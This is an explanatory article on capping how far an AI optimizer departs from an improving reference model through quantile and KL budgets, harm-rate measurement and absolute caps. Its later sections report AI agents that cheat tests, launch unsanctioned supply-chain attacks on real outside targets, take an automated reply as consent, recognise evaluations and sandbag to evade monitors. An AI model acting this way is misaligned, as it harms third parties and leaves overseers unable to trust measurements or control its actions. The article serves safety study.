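# Limiting an AI Optimizer as Its Reference Model Improves: Capability-Indexed Budgets and Absolute Caps

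## Why a fixed limit weakens when the reference policy improves

Developers usually build an AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent in two stages. They first train a model to imitate a large body of human work, then adjust it to score higher on some measure of good results. The second stage can go wrong because the measure never quite matches what the developers want. One family of safety proposals therefore limits how far the adjusted system may move from its starting point, which is called the reference policy or base policy. A policy is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. People have some grounds to trust the reference policy's behaviour, for instance because it imitates human experts.

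Most of these proposals treat the reference policy as fixed. But developers replace their models with more capable ones, and a limit that was strict enough for the old reference may be far too loose for the new one. One response is to tighten the limit by a stated rule as the reference's evaluated capability rises (a capability-indexed budget). Another is to keep using an older, weaker model as the reference. A third is to add ceilings that don't depend on the reference, either on what the system may use, such as money or computing time (a resource cap), or on how much it may change in the world (an effect cap).

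### The proxy reward and Goodhart's law

The second stage raises the proxy reward, a score that only imperfectly matches what the designers want. For coding agents, the score is often whether a program passes its tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. One altered test requires a function that checks for prime numbers to return "false" for 7. A program that follows the instructions fails this test, so passing it requires cheating, such as adding a line that returns "false" for 7. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set built from multi-file software projects, despite instructions to put the specification before the tests.

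Passing tests and correct code normally go together, which is why the tests looked like a good measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in data tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes, an effect now called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms behind it. A proxy can be noisy, it can correlate with the goal without causing it, and other agents can manipulate it. The fourth mechanism, extremal Goodhart, is the most relevant to the limits discussed here. The correlation holds over the range of typical actions but breaks down outside it, so weak optimization may give no warning of what strong optimization will do.

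It makes sense to stay near typical actions if the proxy still works there. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher writing down a reward may forget to mention some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The teacher's own behaviour is supposed to supply what the reward lacks.

### Two ways to measure a departure

One way to stay near typical actions is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks at random within that fraction, in proportion to how likely the reference policy was to take each action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes it as a mixture of imitation and optimization. At q = 1 it copies the reference policy, and as q shrinks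 towards zero it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action the reference policy would ever take.

Write π₀(a) for the probability of action a under the reference policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and let M be the score at the edge of the best fraction q. Then:

- Q(a) = π₀(a) / q, if a scores above M
- Q(a) = 0, if a scores below M
- actions that score exactly M share whatever probability remains

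*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides that remainder among tied actions in proportion to their probability under the reference policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the definition with a small numerical example. A model can give three answers. Two are ordinary, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" with a probability of 2% and an acceptability of only 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its proxy reward to 0.64, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the ordinary answers. A system that maximizes the proxy always gives the hack. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the hack with probability 0.02 / 0.1, or 20%, and the best answer the other 80% of the time. Its average acceptability is 0.80, which is higher than that of both the unoptimized model (about 0.74)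 and the maximizer (0.4).

If a new model replaces the old one and produces the hack 10% of the time instead of 2%, the quantilizer with the same q will produce the hack every time.

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It takes the actions of the optimized policy π and asks, on average, by what factor π has made them more likely than they were under π₀, on a logarithmic scale:

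KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The sum runs over all actions, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. In the three-answer case, the divergence from the original model is about 0.85 nats for the quantilizer with q = 0.1 and about 3.9 nats for the maximizer. A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/q) nats, because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original model.

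A KL budget caps the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define the task as maximizing the expected proxy reward while keeping this divergence at or below K. They describe a budget fixed in advance as the consensus recipe against over-optimization. The reason for a budget is an experimental result from Gao and colleagues (2023), which they take as their starting point. As K grows, the true reward at first rises roughly with the square root of K, but beyond some point it stalls or falls while the system continues to optimize the proxy.

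Many developers penalize divergence from the reference policy instead of setting a hard ceiling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma this creates. If the reference policy is poor, staying close to it keeps the result poor, but if developers relax the penalty, the system can exploit errors in the proxy. A better reference policy seems to solve this, since the system could stay just as close to it and do better work. That is a good reason to upgrade, but the upgrade also weakens the limit, even though nobody has changed it.

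### The basic inequality

Let p be the base harm rate: the probability that the reference policy, left unoptimized, causes some particular harm on one task. The harm can be any event, and some set H of actions brings it about. (For an agent that works in many steps, an "action" here is the whole course of work on the task.)

Carey proves that a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. For actions above the edge this is just the definition. Actions at the edge get only what is left over, and that is at most their own reference probability divided by q. Adding up over the actions in H gives

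Q(H) ≤ π₀(H) / q = p / q

Given p, an operator can bound the chance of harm without knowing which actions are in H or how the proxy reward goes wrong. Because the bound assumes nothing about how the proxy ranks harmful actions, p/q is a worst case. The quantilizer reaches it only when every harmful action scores in the top fraction, as the hack did above. If the proxy ranks harmful actions near the bottom, the quantilizer is safer than its reference.

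*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, states the same relation in terms of expected cost. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The announcement adds that everything depends on how one specifies that distribution. *Embedded Agency* describes choosing an acceptable level of risk and solving for the fraction, but then raises the questions of where "trusted" distributions come from and how to estimate their error. The bound also holds for an exact quantilizer, and Carey notes that a trained system only approximates one.

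An invented example, which later sections reuse, shows how the bound changes over a series of upgrades. A company uses an agent to maintain its software. It worries that the agent will tamper with the checks on its own work, so that a faulty change goes live unnoticed. The company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of this per task, which is its risk tolerance, ε. It sets q = 0.01 and keeps that value across four successive reference models.

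| Reference model | Base harm rate p | Bound p/q at q = 0.01 | Against the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 100 times below |
| B | 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | exactly at it |
| C | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 10 times above |
| D | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 1 in 10 (0.1) | 1,000 times above |

With model A, the bound on the harm is below the company's tolerance, and with model B it equals it. After the third upgrade, to model D, the guarantee allows the harm on one task in ten. The agent may well do better than that, since the bound is a worst case, but the company no longer has an argument that it will. The agent has stayed within the same 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100) of its reference throughout, so an auditor who checked only the limit would have found no problem. Model D also exceeds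 the tolerance before any optimization, so no choice of q can bring the agent's bound within it.

### Why the base harm rate can rise, and why it can fall

The example assumes that p goes up with each model. Whether it does so in reality depends on the harm.

Some harms take skill. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophic risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy reward based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random could not do this, and would struggle even to write a change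 that the maintainers accept.

Marklund and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition, there is a proxy reward with which an agent that stays close enough to a base policy does better than the base policy alone. But the theorem assumes an "uninformed" base policy, which knows nothing about the environment or what the designer wants and is harmless largely because of that ignorance. Modern pretrained models are far from uninformed, so we can infer little from the theorem about an agent held close to a capable reference.

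We can split p into how often the reference policy attempts something harmful and how often those attempts succeed. Model A might try to tamper with its checks on 1 task in 1,000 and succeed once in 100,000 attempts, so p would be 1 in 100 million. If Model D tried only twice as often but succeeded half the time, p would be 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of this increase comes from greater skill rather than more frequent attempts.

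The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It uses a generative model trained on human text as the base distribution and supposes that someone prompts it to write as an unusually capable person would. The drafts get better, but they come from "a riskier class of actions", those that very capable agents take. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that the risks of reward hacking (scoring well on a proxy without doing the intended task) scale directly with capability. This claim is an argument about the structure of proxy rewards, not a measured base rate.

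A better model could also have a lower p. Many harms are mistakes, such as when a weak model misreads a file path and deletes customer records, or misunderstands a request and switches off the wrong service. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. It may also be better at following instructions, including the instruction to leave the checks alone, so it would try to tamper less often even as its skill made each attempt more likely to succeed. If model D tried to tamper on only 1 task in a million and succeeded half the time, its rate would be 1 in 2 million. That is lower than model B's rate, so the old q would still be strict enough. A company that tightened its limit anyway would lose useful work without gaining any safety it needed.

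Published results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did on the impossible software tasks, but the newer, more capable models they tested from Anthropic's Claude family cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These rates come from finished products that have already been through reward optimization, so they are base harm rates only if a developer uses such a product as its next reference policy, and only for similar tasks. In the coding-agent tests in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), attempts to dig up a hidden answer were rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest. If an operator gives a stronger reference policy harder work, p could rise for that reason alone.

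Different harms can also move in opposite directions in the same model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several training methods on models of different sizes. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters they reduced it in none, while all ten runs reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour far outside what it covered. The experiment measured the effects of training methods rather than base rates, so it doesn't show whether larger reference models are more dangerous. But it does make it hard to defend a single harm rate for a model, or a rule that assumes every harm changes in the same direction. An operator has to measure p separately for each kind of harm on each new reference.

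### What each kind of limit holds constant

Quantile and KL budgets both set limits relative to the reference. A quantile budget caps the factor by which any action may become more likely than under the reference at 1/q. A KL budget caps the average logarithm of that factor. Neither cap takes harm into account, so with q fixed, the permitted risk is p/q, which rises and falls in proportion to the reference's own risk, p.

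An absolute limit stays the same whichever model is in use. For example, the company could allow its agent to change one service per task and use at most an hour of computing time, whether the agent runs model A or model D. A more skilled agent may still do more damage with one service and one hour. The company can enforce the limit without estimating p, but someone still has to judge what the most capable agent could do within it.

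The risk tolerance ε is also absolute, but it is a standard that no software setting can enforce directly by holding the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000. A capability-indexed budget is meant to meet this standard indirectly by adjusting q or the KL budget to offset changes in p, so its reliability depends on how accurately p is estimated. Keeping a weaker reference policy leaves q unchanged and keeps p at its measured value, provided the tasks and the agent's environment have not changed since the measurement.

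## Measuring the harm rate and the capability score

A rule that resets the limit at each upgrade must base the new limit on some measurement. The most direct choice is the base harm rate p. Since the bound on risk is p/q, an estimate of p that is ten times too low makes the bound ten times too low. The alternative is to use a capability score, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes, as a proxy for p, assuming that more capable reference models are more dangerous. Capability scores are much easier to measure because they count frequent events, whereas harm must be very rare for p to be tolerable.

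### Counting clean runs

To estimate p, an operator can run the reference policy on many tasks without optimization and count the harms. Suppose N runs produce none. If the runs are independent, a policy with harm rate p gets through all of them cleanly with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The probability of observing no harm falls to 5% when pN equals ln 20, or about 3. A policy with a harm rate above 3/N would have had a more than 95% chance of causing at least one harm, so an operator who observed no harm can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

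Model A in the earlier example had a rate of 1 in 100 million, and certifying that takes about 300 million clean runs. At an hour per run, this is roughly 34,000 years of machine time. The company could do fewer runs, because it only has to show that p/q is within its tolerance. With q = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, p can be as high as 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million clean runs to certify. That is still far too many for long tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives $168 as the median cost of one long hacking run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million.

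If a harm occurs during testing, the results still put an upper limit on the harm rate. The 95% limit rises to about 4.7/N after one harm and 6.3/N after two. But every run has to stay in the count, since someone who restarts the count after each harm will eventually get a harm-free stretch from almost any model.

N is easy to overstate. If reviewers catch only half of the harms, the limit doubles to 6/N. Repeated runs of one task count for less than runs of different tasks, because a policy that is safe on a task once will probably be safe on it again. The test tasks also have to resemble the ones the new model will get.

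### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of harms leaves out how likely each task was to cause one. Two tasks may both end safely even though one had a 1 in 20 chance of causing harm and the other 1 in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each query and called it the elicitation probability. The average of this probability over all tasks in deployment is p.

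Often a few queries carry most of the risk, and a small test set is unlikely to include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad those are from the riskiest queries that the test does include. They turn each elicitation probability P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the share S of queries above a score ψ roughly follows

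ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to higher scores. The riskiest of n queries should score near the point where S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. On this line the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore still predict that the riskiest query in 100,000 would go wrong one time in ten.

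The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the single riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Yet the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of total risk over a whole deployment, which are closer to what an operator needs for p, were somewhat more accurate, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20, when made from 1,000 queries.

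The harm rate would be harder to measure for a software agent. In most of these experiments the harm was one specific sentence, so the researchers could compute its probability in a single pass through the model, however small it was. An agent can tamper with its checks in many ways, so the operator would have to run each task many times and count how often it tampered. When Jones and colleagues tried this with short chatbot answers, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

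They also tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. To forecast for 100 million tasks within that range, a company would need about 100,000 test tasks and an elicitation probability for each. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it can't forecast risks from new kinds of work.

### Harms that nobody listed

Both methods need a definition of the harm before counting it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could hack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that some of the agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to slip malicious code into software that the real target relied on.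 The people it attacked had nothing to do with the evaluation. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

AISI now has a rate for this kind of attack, but only because the incident led it to build tests for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI's view that spotting failures that earlier models never showed is still "an urgent and open technical question".

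To address this, an operator can define harm by permission instead of mechanism, for instance as any action on a system that the task does not list. That definition would have covered the July attack without anyone having to foresee it, though it would miss an agent that misuses a file it is allowed to edit. The operator can also keep the transcripts of all test runs, so that when a new kind of harm is discovered, reviewers can search them and calculate its rate for earlier models too.

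I. J. Good published a rule of thumb in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work, for estimating the chance that the next run shows a kind of harm never seen before. The chance is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by N, the number of runs. If four kinds of misconduct each turned up once in 10,000 runs, the chance would be about 4 in 10,000. That alone would exceed the tolerance of the company in the example. The estimate covers only harms that a reviewer would recognize on sight.

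### Rates that rose and rates that fell

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) compared three OpenAI models for AISI. A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent must solve a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it. The team ran each scenario five times, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. GPT-5.5 never tried to plant malicious code in an outside project. By the exact figures that Help Net Security gives, Sol (GPT-5.6) tried it 6.3% of the time and the pre-release GPT-6 Astra 29.2%.

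If a developer used Astra as its next reference and gave it tasks like these, the bound p/q would reach 100% at q = 0.292, so a quantilizer that kept the best quarter of Astra's actions (q = 0.25) would have no guarantee.

The increase looks real, but its size is uncertain. Ten of the scenarios were the ones that had drawn the most attacks from Astra in early testing, which biases the comparison against it. But those ten are only a tenth of the total, and even if Astra had attacked in every one of their runs, it would still have attacked in more than a fifth of the others. The attack rate also depends on skill. Many runs ended while the model was stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, so a model that was just as willing to attack but worse at creating fake accounts would have had a lower rate. The zero for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that it never attacks, because even 500 runs without an attack would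 only put its rate below 0.6%, and Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios than the other models.

The rate also depended heavily on the instructions, which matters more to an operator. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the ten most productive scenarios: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks by Astra fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a larger change than the one between Sol and Astra. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs on these scenarios. The automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as consent. A deployment where a person answers "no" could have a very different p.

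Other rates also fell from Sol to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a roughly 18-fold drop. But OpenAI trained Astra against similar automated attacks, so this drop probably reflects the training more than any general gain in ability. The company also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

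Some rates barely changed between models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules of AISI's hacking tests 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, differences this small could easily be chance. Defences can also improve. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes one generation earlier. But that figure describes a product with its safeguards, which a developer might not carry over to a reference policy.

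### Capability scores as a stand-in

A capability score can set an upper limit on the harm rate p, because p can't be higher than the rate at which attempts succeed, but it can't show whether p has risen or fallen. If a model fails at a task even when asked to succeed, its intentions matter less. In 2024 AISI published a template for safety arguments of this sort, based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks.

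The rule of three applies to failures too. A dozen failed attempts only show that the success rate is below about 22%. To put the rate at 1 in a million, evaluators have to judge that the task is far beyond the model, and that judgement can stop being true within one model generation.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and did not deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The test had some flaws that helped the models, including a misconfigured router that gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the score went from 0% to 100% in a single step, so a capability-indexed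 rule could no longer use it to support a limit on p.

Capability scores can be hard to interpret even when they are not at either end of the scale. One common measure is a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete on its own. AISI reports that on its hacking tasks this length has been doubling every few months. The measured horizon depends on whether testers count runs in which the model cheated as failures, which lowers it, or as successes, which raises it. If a model's horizon were 10 hours by the first method and 80 hours by the second, a rule that doubled q with every doubling of the horizon would set q eight times higher under the second. A horizon also means little once it exceeds the longest tasks in the test.

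The harness, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its moves, also affects the results. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved the results on Zero Energy. In separate work, AISI found that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes both its measured capability and how fast the field seems to advance.

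A standard harness makes sense for comparing models from different companies. But an operator setting a safety limit wants to know the most its own agent could do, and the score with the best harness and the largest budget may be a closer estimate of that.

### Models that recognize a test

These measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. A model may instead recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests are not hard to recognize. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and inferred who its human operator was, despite measures to prevent this.

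The rule of three does not hold if a model behaves well only when it notices a test. If it recognizes 90% of the test runs, only the other 10% are evidence of its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3/N to 30/N. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no upper limit. Extrapolation has the same weakness, because a model that is safe in every test produces no near misses to extrapolate from.

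Awareness can also push the measured rate up. Astra sometimes justified its attacks by writing that the targets were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over Sol. They aren't sure, because Astra's stated reasons were unreliable. It once called a string fake for having 63 characters, when the string had the correct 64. So an operator can't fix the problem by multiplying p by a standard factor, because nobody knows whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

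Underestimating a model's capability is the dangerous error, because a capability-indexed rule then sets a looser limit. A model can cause this error by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when staff pushed it to evade their monitors. Those results show no sign that Astra sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its visible reasoning, so if Astra did sandbag, reading that reasoning would be a weaker check than it was for Sol.

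*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a progression in which models first exploit superficial features of a score, then the judge that awards it, and finally the tests and logs themselves. If that is right, measurements become less trustworthy just when the operator relies on them most. AISI reads the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results. An operator could also read the transcripts of suspicious failures.

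### What to do at each model change

A workable procedure has to allow for these errors without pretending to remove them.

1. Measure again whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its type of work changes. One extra sentence changed Astra's attack rate sixfold, so a rate measured under old instructions may be useless under new ones.

2. For each harm, run the unoptimized reference on as many different real tasks as the budget allows, in a copy of the working environment where nothing can do damage. Record the number of harms, the share of planted harms that reviewers catch, and how often the model remarks that it is in a test.

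3. Feed the upper 95% limit on p into the rule, never the observed frequency. For 4 attacks in 49 runs the frequency is 8% but the limit is about 18%, and higher still if repeated runs of the same scenario resemble each other. With ten separate harms, use 5.3/N in place of 3/N for those with no failures, so that all ten limits hold together with 95% confidence.

4. Use extrapolation as an alarm. If the forecast is worse than the limit from counting, use the forecast. If it is better, ignore it, because its errors are sometimes enormous.

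5. Let a capability score tighten the limit but never loosen it. Where harnesses or scoring methods disagree, take the highest reading.

6. Treat an instrument as saturated once a model passes every task or its reading leaves the range that the instrument's makers vouch for. The score is then only a lower bound on capability, and the rule can't use it to set a budget.

A saturated test may still show differences in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into Zero Energy every time, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. Harder tests may also exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 neither of the two models the security company compared could solve any of its "Elite" hacking challenges. If no usable test remains and direct counts of p can't reach the tolerance, the operator has no basis for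 resetting the budget. It can keep the old reference in service, or use the new one only under limits that don't depend on its score.

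## Shrinking the quantile budget as capability rises

The company in the earlier example kept q at 0.01 while its reference models grew riskier. It could have raised q instead. A quantilizer causes the harm with probability at most p/q, so it stays within the risk tolerance ε as long as p/q ≤ ε, which rearranges to

q ≥ p/ε

At each upgrade, the company would measure p for the new model, take the upper end of the estimate, and divide it by ε to get q. A larger q means a smaller budget, because the agent picks from a wider share of what the reference policy would do.

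With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, q must be at least 0.0001 for model A, 0.01 for model B and 0.1 for model C. For model D the formula gives 10, but q can't go above 1, so no quantile budget meets the tolerance.

### The price of a larger q

A larger q costs proxy reward, and the amount depends on how widely the reference policy's scores vary. Suppose they follow a normal distribution. The average score in the best fraction q then lies

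g(q) = φ(z) / q

standard deviations above the reference policy's own average. Here z is the cut-off that a fraction q of the actions exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. For q = 0.01 the cut-off is 2.33 and the average above it is 2.67.

A better model also starts from a higher average, which should make up for some of the loss. In the table, we assume that each new model's average is one standard deviation higher than the last one's, with the same spread. The table also gives each budget in bits, log₂(1/q), the number of times the quantilizer may halve the field of candidate actions.

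| Reference model | Smallest permitted q | Bits of selection | Reference average | Gain from selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| B | 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| D | none | none | 3 | none | none |

After two upgrades the agent scores slightly lower than it did with model A. The tighter budget has absorbed the whole improvement.

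If the spread stays the same, an upgrade that moves the budget from q to q′ produces a net gain only when the reference average rises by more than g(q) − g(q′). This threshold is 1.29 standard deviations from A to B and 0.91 from B to C. Each tenfold rise in p also reduces the gain from selection by more than the one before. Going from q = 0.0001 to 0.001 reduces it by 0.59 standard deviations, the next two steps by 0.70 and 0.91, and the step from 0.1 to 1 by 1.75, because selection then stops. The rule therefore sacrifices fairly little performance while the reference is very safe, but much more as p approaches ε.

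A more consistent model also gains less from selection, because its top scores are closer to its average. If model C's scores varied half as much, selection would add only 0.88 and the total would drop to 2.88.

These totals are in proxy reward, which overstates the gain from selection. If half of the variance in the scores is noise unrelated to quality, only about half of that gain is real. Assuming the rise in the reference average is entirely real, the totals for A, B and C become 1.98, 2.33 and 2.88, and both upgrades are worth having. An operator with little trust in its proxy therefore gives up less by tightening the budget than the table suggests.

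Uncertainty about p also lowers the agent's score. If testing could only show that model B's rate was below 3 in a million, the company would have to set q to 0.03 and lose another 0.40 standard deviations. Underestimating p doesn't show up as a loss, because the agent scores higher.

Many tasks have no scale of quality, because the code either works or it doesn't. Let s be the useful rate, the probability that the reference policy produces an acceptable solution without optimization. In the best case the proxy ranks every acceptable solution at the top, and the quantilizer finds one with probability s/q, or every time if s is at least q. With the smallest permitted q this becomes

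success rate = min(1, εs/p)

Until the agent's success rate reaches 1, an upgrade helps only if it raises the model's success rate s by a larger factor than its harm rate p. Suppose model A solves a hard task once in 100,000 attempts. At q = 0.0001, the agent succeeds 10% of the time. Model B's harm rate is 100 times as high, so it would have to solve the task once in 1,000 attempts to match that 10%.

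### Taylor's guarantee and its optimality

A common alternative to quantilizing is "best-of-N", which draws N attempts from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It makes no action more than N times as likely as under the reference, so best-of-10 has the same worst case as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But if scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 raises the average score by only 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer.

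Two theorems in Taylor's paper explain why the quantilizer does better. The first shows that its expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, for any cost that is never negative. The second, as MIRI summarizes it, shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies that meet this bound.

Suppose a strategy makes some action 20 times as likely as the reference does. If all of the cost lies on that action, the strategy has 20 times the reference's expected cost. So to guarantee at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, a strategy can't make any action more than 10 times as likely. The strategy that gets the most proxy reward within this limit is the quantilizer with q = 0.1. It makes the action with the highest proxy reward 10 times as likely, then does the same for each action down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

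One suggested improvement is to discard the top of the ranking, where exploits of the proxy seem most likely, and sample between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. The agent then picks from 9% of the reference's actions instead of 10%, which raises the worst-case factor from 10 to 11.1. The average score also falls, because the highest-scoring actions are excluded. This can still be a good idea if the operator has evidence that harmful actions cluster in the top 1%. Taylor's theorem applies to operators without such evidence.

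### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be bad. Carey drops that assumption and splits the true reward into the proxy reward U and a hidden reward I, which covers everything U misses. The operator knows only that the reference policy's average hidden reward is at least −k. The best strategy, meaning the one with the highest worst-case true reward, depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can be.

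| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | Its average U, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Full optimization or pure imitation | Highest U minus c, or average U of the reference minus k |
| No limit either way | Pure imitation | Average U of the reference minus k |

When the hidden reward has an upper limit, the term with c appears because benefits from some actions can mask larger harms from others. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10 if hidden benefits are impossible (c = 0), but can reach 19 if they can be as large as 1 (c = 1).

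When the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, all of the hidden benefit may lie on the low-scoring actions that a quantilizer throws away. Every action that it keeps could then have the worst possible hidden reward, −c, so it might as well have taken the highest-scoring action. (Carey's theorem for this case, as he words it, puts every strategy's guarantee at or below both alternatives. His proof supports only the weaker claim that no strategy beats the better of the two.)

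Without limits, any departure from the reference policy can be disastrous. An agent that departs from it must take some action more often and another less often. The first may be terrible and the second wonderful, so that their effects cancel out under the reference policy but not under the agent's.

None of this weakens the rule q ≥ p/ε for a specified harm, since a probability can't go below zero. But the rule doesn't protect good behavior that the proxy doesn't reward. Suppose model B reports half of the security holes it finds, and reports lower its score because they take time. A quantilizer may stop reporting entirely. If the company counts a missed report as a harm, p is 50% and no value of q meets the tolerance. The company would do better to add the reports to the proxy reward.

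In Carey's first case, an operator who can express the harm in units of proxy reward can also choose the q with the best guarantee instead of fixing a tolerance. With normal scores and no hidden benefits, that means maximizing g(q) − k/q, where k is the reference's expected hidden loss in standard deviations. The best q is 0.01 when k is 0.0034, and 0.1 when k is 0.047. The budget therefore still tightens as the reference gets riskier, though somewhat less than in proportion.

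### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where a strong optimizer could exploit the proxy. He ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction, with five random seeds for each setting.

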